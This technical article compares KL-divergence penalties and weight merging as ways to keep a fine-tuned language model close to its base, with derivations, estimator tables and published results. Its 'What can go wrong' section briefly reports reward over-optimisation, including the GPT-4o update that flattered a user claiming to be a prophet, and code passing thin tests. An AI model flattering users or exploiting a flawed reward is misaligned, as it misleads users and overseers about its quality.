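# KL penalties and weight merging: two ways to keep a fine-tuned model close to its base

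## What drift is, and the two ways to limit it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a broadly trained neural network on narrower material. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, or an assistant into a specialist in a field such as contract law. The extra training usually teaches what it should, but it also tends to change other behaviour. The contract-law model might write worse code than it used to, or answer requests it once refused. Drift is any change in a model's behaviour that fine-tuning causes and its developers did not intend.

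Two methods are widely used to limit drift. The first adds a KL penalty to the training objective, which grows as the model's outputs diverge from those of a frozen earlier copy. The second trains the model without constraining drift, then averages the new weights with the old ones, which is a form of merging.

### Base models and the ways to fine-tune them

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program generates an answer by repeatedly drawing a token and appending it to the text. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next token across a large share of the text on the web. The resulting model completes text but does not yet hold a conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows how Llama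 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gives the right name, then continues with a deadline under a gambling law and the privileges of farmers under a plant-breeding treaty. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops.

The base model is the model as it stood before the fine-tuning in question, with weights θ0. Many writers reserve the term for the raw pretrained network, but this relative meaning is more useful for comparing fine-tuning methods. If a company fine-tunes a finished assistant on its own documents, the base model is that assistant, including its refusal behavior. A KL penalty measures divergence from the reference model, written π_ref, which is usually a frozen copy of the base model.

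Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate fixed example answers. The loss on each example is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens, so training makes the answer more likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples, something scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score serves as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the answers using a method such as comparing the final number with a known solution or running tests on code. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) gives the usual order as pretraining, then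 SFT on instructions, then reinforcement learning. Each stage uses the model from the previous stage as its base.

Reinforcement learning thus trains on on-policy data, examples sampled from the model being trained. A "policy" here is a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs. SFT usually uses off-policy data, written by people or by another model. The distinction is a little blurry in practice, since Lambert notes that researchers who tune models on preferences also call data on-policy when it comes from the checkpoint just before the current training.

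### Why narrow training has wide effects

Contract law and Python do not sit in separate compartments of the network. The same weights produce every answer, and an update that improves one answer moves others. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, breaks this influence into factors. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes it out for the first token of an answer. Train for one small step on a prompt x with answer y, and the prediction for some other prompt x′ changes by approximately

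Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, or step size. G is the gap between the model's current prediction for x and the example's target. K measures how far a weight change made for x also moves the output for x′, and A is a normalising factor that depends on the current prediction for x′. When G and K are both large, the side effect is large, even if a person would consider the two prompts unrelated. For example, training a model to refuse questions about killing people may also make it more likely to refuse a question about how to kill a Linux process. Chat models in 2023 did refuse that question, although Lambert attributes the refusals partly to the instructions companies gave the models in deployment.

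Broad training data limits such side effects, because the Linux question, or something like it, appears in a later batch and training on it corrects the prediction. Fine-tuning data is usually narrower. If every example concerns contracts, no term in the loss measures damage to the model's coding ability.

It is unclear whether forgetting erases a model's earlier abilities or only suppresses them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as overwriting, in which the updates for the new task replace the parameters that encoded the old one. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, object that a lower score does not establish this, because a model can stop producing something while it keeps the internal representations that supported it. The difference matters for any remedy, since a suppressed ability ought to be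 easier to recover than an erased one.

### What can go wrong

Forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities, is one part of drift, and researchers measure it on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* uses the term catastrophic forgetting when the loss on such tasks is much higher after fine-tuning than before. In practice, researchers choose a list of benchmarks to represent "earlier abilities". Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, average over nine categories: code, instruction following, factuality, general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, working out what pronouns refer to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and refusal of harmful requests.

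Exploiting a flawed reward is a different kind of failure because it shows up on the training prompts themselves. A reward model only approximates what people want. Reinforcement learning searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, and it overrates some of them, such as long, confident or flattering ones. Lambert calls this over-optimisation and considers it unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. He gives the example of the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model told a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". A program that checks answers is harder to exploit, but incorrect code can still pass tests that cover too little.

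Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *SPS* (2026) describes a squeezing effect, in which training keeps moving probability towards tokens that already dominate, until the model seldom tries anything else. Average accuracy can hide this, so researchers also report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model gets each of two questions right 30% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Its average accuracy on a single try rises from 30% to 50%, but its pass@10 falls from 97% to 50%.

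Losing safety training is mechanically a form of forgetting, but an average over abilities hides it. If refusal of harmful requests fell by 45 points and the other eight categories in the list used by Joshi and colleagues held steady, the mean would fall by only 5 points. The developer may not notice the loss either, since ordinary customers of a contract-law model rarely ask it for anything dangerous.

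### Divergence between outputs

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all outcomes y

KL(P, Q) is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Each term in the sum is weighted by the outcome's probability under P, so outcomes common under P dominate, and swapping P and Q changes the result. Reverse KL, or KL(tuned, reference), averages over the tuned model's outputs, while forward KL, or KL(reference, tuned), averages over the reference model's outputs.

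Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B equally often and C almost never. One fine-tuned model has nearly stopped giving B, and another has started giving C.

| Model | A | B | C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly abandons B | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Takes up C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 0.60 |

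(Logarithms are natural.) Which model has moved further depends on the direction of the KL. The model that takes up C has moved further in reverse KL, which contains the term 0.50 × log(0.50/0.02), about 1.61. A and B together reduce this by 0.34. In forward KL, the same log-ratio has the opposite sign and a weight of only 0.02. The model that drops B has moved further in forward KL because of the term 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), about 1.91, which does not occur in reverse KL.

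Now suppose B's probability falls to zero and A's rises to 0.98. The forward KL becomes infinite. The reverse KL is only 0.68, all of it from the extra weight on A, because an answer with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. *TMPO* (2026), which concerns image generators, makes the general point that forward KL forces a model to cover everything the other distribution covers, while reverse KL allows it to settle on a single kind of answer. The usual penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL, so it strongly discourages answers that the reference model would hardly ever give, but discourages a loss of variety much less.

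"Forward" and "reverse" can refer to different quantities. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses them as above, relative to the reference model. When Lambert explains why SFT and reinforcement learning forget differently, he uses them for the divergence from a target distribution, such as the training data.

Training software estimates the reverse KL from samples because it can't feasibly sum over every answer a language model might give. It samples an answer from the tuned model, looks up the probability that the tuned model and the reference each give to every token, and adds up the differences between the log probabilities. A token with probability 0.5 under the tuned model and 0.02 under the reference contributes log 25, or about 3.2. The average over many samples approaches the reverse KL. Reinforcement learning subtracts β times this quantity from the reward, while SFT adds λ times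 a KL term to the loss. A larger β or λ keeps the model closer to the reference.

### Averaging weights

Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines merging as combining networks directly in weight space, without further training data and with little or no optimisation. Its use against forgetting is, by his account, common in practice and less systematically studied than other kinds of merging. The simplest version is a straight-line average of the base weights θ0 and the fine-tuned weights θ:

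θ_merged = (1 − α) θ0 + α θ

The merging weight α is the fine-tuned model's share of the average, so α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) applied this formula to image classifiers by fine-tuning them as usual, then averaging each weight separately with its value in the base model. For example, if a model had only two weights, with values (1.0, −2.0) before fine-tuning and (1.4, −1.0) after, merging would give (1.2, −1.5) at α = 0.5 and (1.1, −1.75) at α = 0.25.

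Averaging the weights does not average the outputs. If the network multiplies its input by both weights in turn, the base model turns an input of 1 into −2.0 and the fine-tuned model turns it into −1.4. The average of those outputs is −1.7, but the merged model gives −1.8. The mismatch can be far larger. Networks with weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but their average, (0, 0), returns zero for every input. Averaging does work for a model and its own fine-tuned descendant, but this is an empirical finding that needs an explanation.

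A KL penalty compares the fine-tuned model's outputs with the base model's during training, on prompts the developer has chosen. The weights can change by any amount as long as those outputs stay close. If the prompts all concern contracts, the penalty doesn't measure drift on code, though a developer can add general prompts if suitable ones are available. Merging instead acts on the weights after training and needs no prompts. It shrinks every weight change by the same proportion, so it affects even abilities that nobody thought to test, but it shrinks the changes that taught the model contract law as much as those that damaged its coding ability.

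### Comparing methods that have a dial

Each method has a setting (β, λ or α) that trades new learning against retention, so comparing the methods at one setting each shows very little about which is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a penalised model gains 20 points on the new task and loses 1 on earlier abilities, while a merged model at α = 0.8 gains 26 and loses 5. Joshi and colleagues define two reasonable rules for choosing between such results. One adds the gain and the change in retention, which puts the merged model ahead, 21 to 19. The other takes the largest gain within a forgetting budget, and a budget of 2 points puts the penalised model ahead. If merging at α = 0.5 gains 22 and loses 1, it wins under both rules, but another β could change that result.

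The same problem arises in unlearning, where researchers try to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that the rule for picking one configuration per method can change the ranking, and reports each method's whole trade-off curve instead. Such a curve, or Pareto front, shows the best retention a method reaches at each level of new-task performance. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) draws its curves by varying each method's main settings. One method is better than another where its curve is higher, and two curves may cross.

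Comparing curves can still favour merging, because one training run yields a merged model for every value of α tried, while each new β requires another run. Merging therefore has more chances to hit a lucky setting on the test data. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) reads the α curve at a fixed level of forgetting, interpolating between neighbouring values, and states that this compares curves. Showing that someone could have picked the right α in advance would require choosing it on separate validation data.

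Lowering the learning rate also limits drift, even in plain fine-tuning. At a rate of zero, the model neither learns nor forgets anything, and small rates keep it near its base without a penalty or merging. A fair test of either method therefore includes plain fine-tuning across a range of learning rates. Otherwise, a penalty or merge may get credit for repairing damage that a lower learning rate would have prevented.

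## The case for penalising divergence during training

The main argument for a KL penalty is that it affects what the model learns as well as how much. A change in the model's answers persists only if it increases the reward enough to outweigh the divergence it causes, whereas a low learning rate limits useful and harmful changes alike. Developers can also measure the divergence at every training step. For reinforcement learning, a short derivation gives the exact distribution of answers that maximises the training objective.

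### Origins in control theory

The penalty is older than large language models. In KL control, a branch of control theory that Kappen and Todorov developed in the 2000s, an agent maximises its reward while staying close to a default behaviour, called the prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied this to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for following rules of music theory. Those rules describe only part of what makes a good melody, and the network had learned the rest from real melodies. In earlier projects, reinforcement learning had overwritten what networks learned in pretraining, so Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalised divergence from it. Listeners found the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing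 than the pretrained network's.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the same penalty on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a reward model trained on people's choices between texts. They used it to keep the answers varied and to keep them within the range where the reward model is reliable. The penalty was also part of their style tasks, because people judged only whether a continuation had a quality such as cheerfulness, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

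### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training looks for the π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where E is the average over answers drawn from π. With β at zero, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. A perfect reward would not prevent it, since even a model that always gives the single best answer has lost its variety, along with any usable measure of its own uncertainty.

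To find the optimum when β is above zero, write both terms as one sum over answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Then take −β outside the sum. Because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the existing logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ] )

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the product in square brackets does not sum to one over all answers. Let Z be its sum, Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

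π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Replacing the product with Z · π*(y) turns the objective into

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

In the earlier example, the reference model gives A and B probability 0.49 each and C probability 0.02. If C earns a reward of 1, the others earn nothing, and β is 0.25, the weight on C grows by a factor of exp(4), about 55. After normalising, C has probability 0.53, and A and B have 0.24 each. A and B are still equally likely because their rewards are equal. The penalty is selective in that the optimum changes the ratio between two answers only if their rewards differ.

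A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly. The last formula for J still applies, so the best policy the network can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π, π*). Ziegler and colleagues tested how close training gets to the optimum on a task with a known reward function. They estimated the optimum by drawing many continuations from the original model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training samples, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

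### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read π* as the result of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. Suppose r(y) is the log of the probability that a text y is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and Bayes' rule gives

P(y | inoffensive) = π_ref(y) · P(inoffensive | y) / P(inoffensive)

The right-hand side is π*, with P(inoffensive) in place of Z. The optimal model therefore has the reference model's distribution, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. For any π, the training objective E[r] − KL(π, π_ref) is at most log P(inoffensive), with equality at π*. Maximising this lower bound is a form of variational inference, a standard way to approximate a Bayesian posterior.

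The smaller β is, the more the evidence counts. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares the likelihood, as if two independent readers had both found the text inoffensive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same dependence, in which a strong penalty produces only a modest update.

This interpretation explains why a penalised model can stay fluent and varied, since conditioning on evidence keeps every answer that fits the evidence. It also separates the choice of target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, sampling from the reference model and keeping each text y with probability exp(r(y)) gives the same distribution without training. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little help in choosing β. It also doesn't explain why reward in RLHF has been observed to grow roughly with the square root of the divergence. The optimum, like the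 penalty, covers only the training prompts.

If π_ref(y) is zero, then π*(y) is zero however large the reward, just as Bayes' rule cannot raise a prior probability of zero. In practice, language models give every token some probability, so an answer may be very rare but not impossible. An answer with a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, where all others earn 0, reaches 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. The harder problem is then finding that answer, because reinforcement learning cannot reward an answer that the model never samples.

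Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, shows that much of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from answers the original model already produces, but rarely. He compared an image generator with a version trained by reinforcement learning under a small KL penalty. With 128 attempts per prompt, the trained version solved 20 prompts that the original missed, and the original solved 3 that the trained version missed. With 1,024 attempts, the original also solved half of the 20. Bhatnagar did not train a version without the penalty, so the result may be due as much to sampling as to the penalty.

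### Right-or-wrong rewards

When a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum has a particularly simple form. Let p be the probability that the reference answers correctly. Every correct answer gains a factor of exp(1/β) and every wrong one a factor of exp(0), which is 1. Before normalising, correct answers therefore have a total weight of p · exp(1/β) and wrong ones 1 − p. Dividing one by the other cancels Z and gives the odds of success at the optimum, where p* is the new success rate:

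p* / (1 − p*) = exp(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

If the reference model succeeds 20% of the time, its odds of success are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is exp(2), about 7.39, which raises the odds to about 1.85 and the success rate to about 65%. The table gives the result for other values of β and other reference models.

| β | Odds multiplied by | p* if p = 0.01 | p* if p = 0.2 | p* if p = 0.6 | KL(π*, π_ref) if p = 0.2 |
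|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.996 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 1.61 |

The success rate that a given β produces depends on how often the reference model already succeeds. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that reaching 90% success takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds 50% of the time. He suggests choosing the target success rate first and working back to β, which requires an estimate of p, the reference model's success rate.

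The last column levels off because the divergence at the optimum never exceeds log(1/p), which is 1.61 when p is 0.2. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. The correct answers keep their relative probabilities, so in theory the model becomes almost perfectly accurate without losing any variety among its correct answers. Dymetman shows that this limit has the smallest reverse KL from the reference of any distribution that is always correct.

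Dymetman also shows that a limited model can end up far from the filtered reference. His toy model writes sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. He restricted the trained model so that its last token could depend only on the middle one. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The filtered reference would have given about 49% to the six correct sequences that use two different tokens. Large networks are far more flexible, but Dymetman saw collapse at small β even when the model could represent the filtered reference, because training took a bad path towards it. A small β therefore protects variety less than the formula suggests.

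### The penalty in training software

To compare the two models' log probabilities, the software also has to run each sampled answer through the frozen reference. This extra forward pass is faster than generating text because the answer already exists, so the network can process all its tokens in parallel.

Developers then use the difference in log probabilities in one of two ways. Ziegler and colleagues subtract it, scaled by β, from the reward, which becomes r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The software treats this as a fixed score for the sampled answer and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The other way is to add an estimate of the KL to the loss and differentiate it directly. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning with checkable answers, made this version popular.

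The choice matters because software estimates the KL from one sampled token at a time, and there are several formulas for doing so. With w = π_ref(token)/π(token), the common ones are

k1 = −log w,  k2 = ½ (log w)²,  k3 = w − 1 − log w

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, X and Y. The tuned model gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference gives X 0.02 and Y 0.98. The true reverse KL is 1.27.

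| Estimator | If the model samples X | If the model samples Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 3.22 | −0.67 | 1.27 |
| k2 | 5.18 | 0.23 | 2.70 |
| k3 | 2.26 | 0.29 | 1.27 |

Both k1 and k3 are right on average, and many developers prefer k3 because it varies less from sample to sample. But only the gradient changes the weights, and it can be wrong even when the estimate is right. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that differentiating a KL estimate usually gives the wrong gradient, and that several open-source releases do this. With k1 in the loss, the gradient averages to zero. The reference's probabilities are constants, so differentiation removes them and leaves only a push to make each sampled token less likely. Since probabilities must sum to one, these pushes cancel out on average, and the term adds noise without keeping the model close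 to the reference. With k3 in the loss, the average gradient is that of the forward KL, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives. For a single token, k2 gives the right gradient even though its value is wrong.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Only k1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient for the KL between whole answers, and training with it was stable. Training was unstable at several values of β with k1 in the loss, and it collapsed with k3 in the reward. Training with k3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, was stable despite the biased gradient. The unbiased version produced better models, both on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training data.

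A run with k3 in the loss does not optimise the objective J, even if its developers describe the penalty as reverse KL, and the odds formula may not predict its result. To reduce the problem, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) lowers the variance by computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token.

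### Monitoring and controlling drift

The same log probabilities let developers monitor drift on the training prompts during training. Lambert notes that researchers watch the KL closely, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL on the new task also predicts how much a model forgets elsewhere. If so, developers could use it to detect forgetting early, without running benchmarks of old abilities.

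Developers can also set a target for the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so for some experiments they chose a target KL and let the software adjust β. The software raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. The targets were 6 for descriptive writing and 10 for cheerful writing.

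Monitoring divergence might provide much of the benefit of penalising it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping the run at a chosen KL, which it counts as an implicit penalty. If so, the case for measuring divergence is stronger than the case for any particular penalty term.

### The penalty in supervised fine-tuning

SFT has no reward, so the penalty joins the usual loss on the example answers, the cross-entropy:

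L = cross-entropy + λ · KL(π, π_ref)

*Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) uses this form, comparing the two models' predictions at each token position. It reports a gain of 2.71 percentage points over plain SFT for a 32-billion-parameter model, and a larger gain for 7-billion-parameter models. The software can compute this KL exactly by summing over the vocabulary at each position, so it needs no estimator. But the positions come from the example answers, so the penalty does not cover texts that only the tuned model would write.

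*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also interprets this loss in Bayesian terms. The cross-entropy is the evidence from the new data, and the penalty expresses a prior belief that the best model is close to the base model. For a small weight change φ, the KL is proportional to φᵀFφ, where the Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the outputs. The penalty therefore restricts weight changes that alter the outputs and barely restricts the rest.

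The SFT penalty does less than the RL one to hold back improbable answers. Consider one token position where the example contains a token to which the reference gives probability p. If the network can fit this position freely, setting the derivative of L to zero gives the token's new probability t:

t / (1 − t) = exp( 1/(λt) ) · p / (1 − p)

This resembles the odds formula, but t now also appears in the exponent, and a small t makes the multiplier huge. With λ = 1 and p = 0.02, the token's probability rises to 0.32. A right-or-wrong reward with β = 1 would raise it only to 0.05, because the reward for a correct answer is never more than 1, whereas the cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability of the example token approaches zero. The other tokens keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

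A model that behaves well at the training positions may still lose abilities elsewhere. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on questions about financial reports with four values of λ. Without a penalty, the model scored 73.4 on the new task and averaged 23.6 on five benchmarks of earlier abilities. These scores fell to 71.3 and 21.3 at λ = 0.01, and to 66.0 and 10.6 at λ = 0.1, so a stronger penalty hurt both. On science questions, raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the new-task score from 81.7 to 75.9 and raised the average on earlier abilities only from 62.5 to 64.3. One of the five benchmarks fell to zero in the worst run, which may indicate a broken answer format more than lost knowledge. These results cover one model and a few settings, but they are evidence against the claim that adding the KL term to SFT reliably prevents forgetting.

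### Learning what the reference finds improbable

Critics object that the penalty blocks learning where the reference is weak. In the worked example, a model at the optimum for β = 0.5 still answers wrongly 35% of the time, and further training would not help. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the usual penalty tying the model to the reference's overall success rate and particular mistakes, as well as to its correct answers.

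The simplest reply is to lower β. By the odds formula, β = 0.1 would bring the same model above 99.9%, and the divergence at the optimum would still be at most 1.61. But moving nearly all the probability to a single answer that the reference gives once in a million attempts produces a KL divergence of about 13.8. A lower β also boosts all rare answers with the same reward equally, including those that a flawed reward model overrates.

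Developers can also change the reference. SFT on a few good examples makes a rare answer more common, and the resulting model can then be the reference for reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that the reference is usually an instruction-tuned model, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. *EMA Policy Gradient* replaces the frozen copy with a moving average of the model's recent weights. Each of these changes gives the model more room to learn, but the penalty no longer measures drift that the new reference already contains.

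*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* proposes a narrower penalty, which applies only to the relative probabilities of correct answers. A model that reached the theoretical optimum would always be correct and would keep the reference's variety among correct answers. In the paper's experiments, the penalty balanced learning and retention better than existing penalties. It requires both a program to recognise correct answers and training prompts on which the reference produced at least one. It answers the objection for mathematics or code with good tests, but it cannot protect a writing style or a habit of refusing harmful requests unless someone can write a reliable check for it.

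## The case for merging after training

Merging lets a developer decide how much drift to accept after training, whereas a KL penalty requires that decision beforehand because β or λ affects every update. During fine-tuning, no penalty in the loss restricts how the model learns the new task, and the training software doesn't have to load or query a reference model. One run yields a range of models, so a developer who later wants less forgetting can lower α without retraining. This works even on a model that someone else trained, as long as both sets of weights are available.

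A range of models that takes little compute to produce is useful only if the models are about as good as ones trained separately for each trade-off. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rewarded soups* with LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta. For two summarisation tasks, they trained one copy on a reward for completeness and another on a reward for factual accuracy, then averaged the two copies in varying proportions. For comparison, they trained a separate copy on each of several weighted sums of the two rewards. The two approaches produced similar trade-off curves. Measured by the area between each curve and an ideal point, where less is better, averaging was slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). They averaged two fine-tuned models, so the result supports merging a fine-tuned model with its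 base only by analogy.

### WiSE-FT

Averaging parameters is a decades-old idea in convex optimisation. In 2021, Wortsman and colleagues used it to counter drift in image classifiers, in a method they called WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). They worked mainly with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify an image without any fine-tuning by picking the class name that makes the best caption. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, made it better at ImageNet but worse at recognising the same kinds of object in other settings.

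They measured this on five further datasets: a re-collected version of ImageNet (V2), artistic renditions (R), sketches, objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet), and photographs that an older network had misclassified (A). The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | CLIP before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | Merged, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
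| R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |
| Mean without ImageNet | 73.4 | 68.6 | 76.9 |

The merged model beat both models it was made from on all six datasets. Picking the best α separately for ImageNet and for the five-dataset mean would have added only 0.3 points to the first and 0.5 points to the second.

Using a smaller CLIP model, Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, and also tried penalizing the squared distance from the original weights. None of these changes, including a lower learning rate, matched the curve that merging produced. Only a running average of the weights, kept during training, did. They also found that the ImageNet score was a poor indicator of drift. Two learning rates whose ImageNet results were 0.3 points apart differed by as much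 as 8 points on the other datasets.

These experiments cover a mild kind of drift, since the task in all six datasets was to name objects. Drafting contracts and writing Python are quite different tasks, and the success of WiSE-FT does not guarantee that averaging the weights would produce a model that can do both.

### The procedure and its variants

Merging a language model with its base takes four steps:

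1. Fine-tune as usual, and keep a copy of the base weights θ0.
2. Compute the average for several values of α, for example 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9.
3. Score each merged model on validation data for the new task and on benchmarks of earlier abilities.
4. Choose α by a rule fixed in advance, such as the largest gain within a forgetting budget, and test the chosen model once on fresh data.

Published defaults are a poor substitute for step 3. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the task. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) favoured merging over a KL penalty in its experiments and recommends α = 0.2. In its formula, that makes the fine-tuned model only a fifth of the average.

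The simplest variant uses different values of α for different layers. Lin and colleagues divide the network into three blocks and hold the mean of the three α values fixed. They then choose the values that make the merged model most likely to produce high-reward answers previously sampled from the fine-tuned model. Using six or nine blocks gave slightly worse results, probably because of overfitting.

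Spherical averaging follows an arc between the two weight vectors instead of a straight line. The midpoint of a straight line is closer to the origin than either end, and the arc avoids this shrinkage. The correction makes little difference when merging a model with its own base, because the two vectors point in almost the same direction. If fine-tuning turns the weight vector by 0.01 radians, the straight-line midpoint is too short by about one part in 80,000.

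TIES merges several fine-tuned models, which may have changed the same weight in opposite directions. It first discards each model's smallest changes. Then, for each weight, it picks the sign with the larger total change and averages only the changes with that sign. With a single fine-tuned model there are no conflicts, so only the first step has any effect.

Developers can also merge repeatedly as training proceeds, which *Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes as a recent development in continual learning.

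### Why an average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights is nearly the same as averaging the outputs if fine-tuning has moved the weights only a short way. Let Δ = θ − θ0 be the change, and let f be any one of the model's outputs, such as the score for a particular token. Expanding f to second order around θ0 gives

f(θ0 + αΔ) ≈ (1−α) f(θ0) + α f(θ) − ½ α(1−α) ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The first two terms are the average of the outputs, and the third is the error. In the earlier network with two weights, which multiplies its input by both, Δ is (0.4, 1.0) and ΔᵀHΔ is 0.8. At α = 0.5 the error is −0.1, exactly the gap between the averaged output of −1.7 and the merged model's −1.8. Halving Δ would cut it to a quarter.

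Averaging the outputs of several models, known as ensembling, is a well-tested way to improve accuracy. Rame and colleagues also explain merging as an approximation of ensembling. In their image-captioning experiments, ensembling did better than merging, but it requires running both networks on every input.

The expansion guarantees nothing once the weights have moved further, so researchers test the line between two models directly. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define the error barrier between models A and B as

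barrier = max over α of E((1−α)θ_A + αθ_B) − ½ [E(θ_A) + E(θ_B)]

where E is the error rate. If the barrier is about zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity.

This definition suits models that are about equally good, which a base model and its fine-tuned version are not. Wortsman and colleagues therefore compare the merged model's accuracy with a weighted average of the two models' accuracies, (1−α) times the base model's plus α times the fine-tuned model's. Sending a random share α of the queries to the fine-tuned model and the rest to the base would achieve that average without merging. On ImageNet and the five other datasets, the merged model was at least that accurate at every α.

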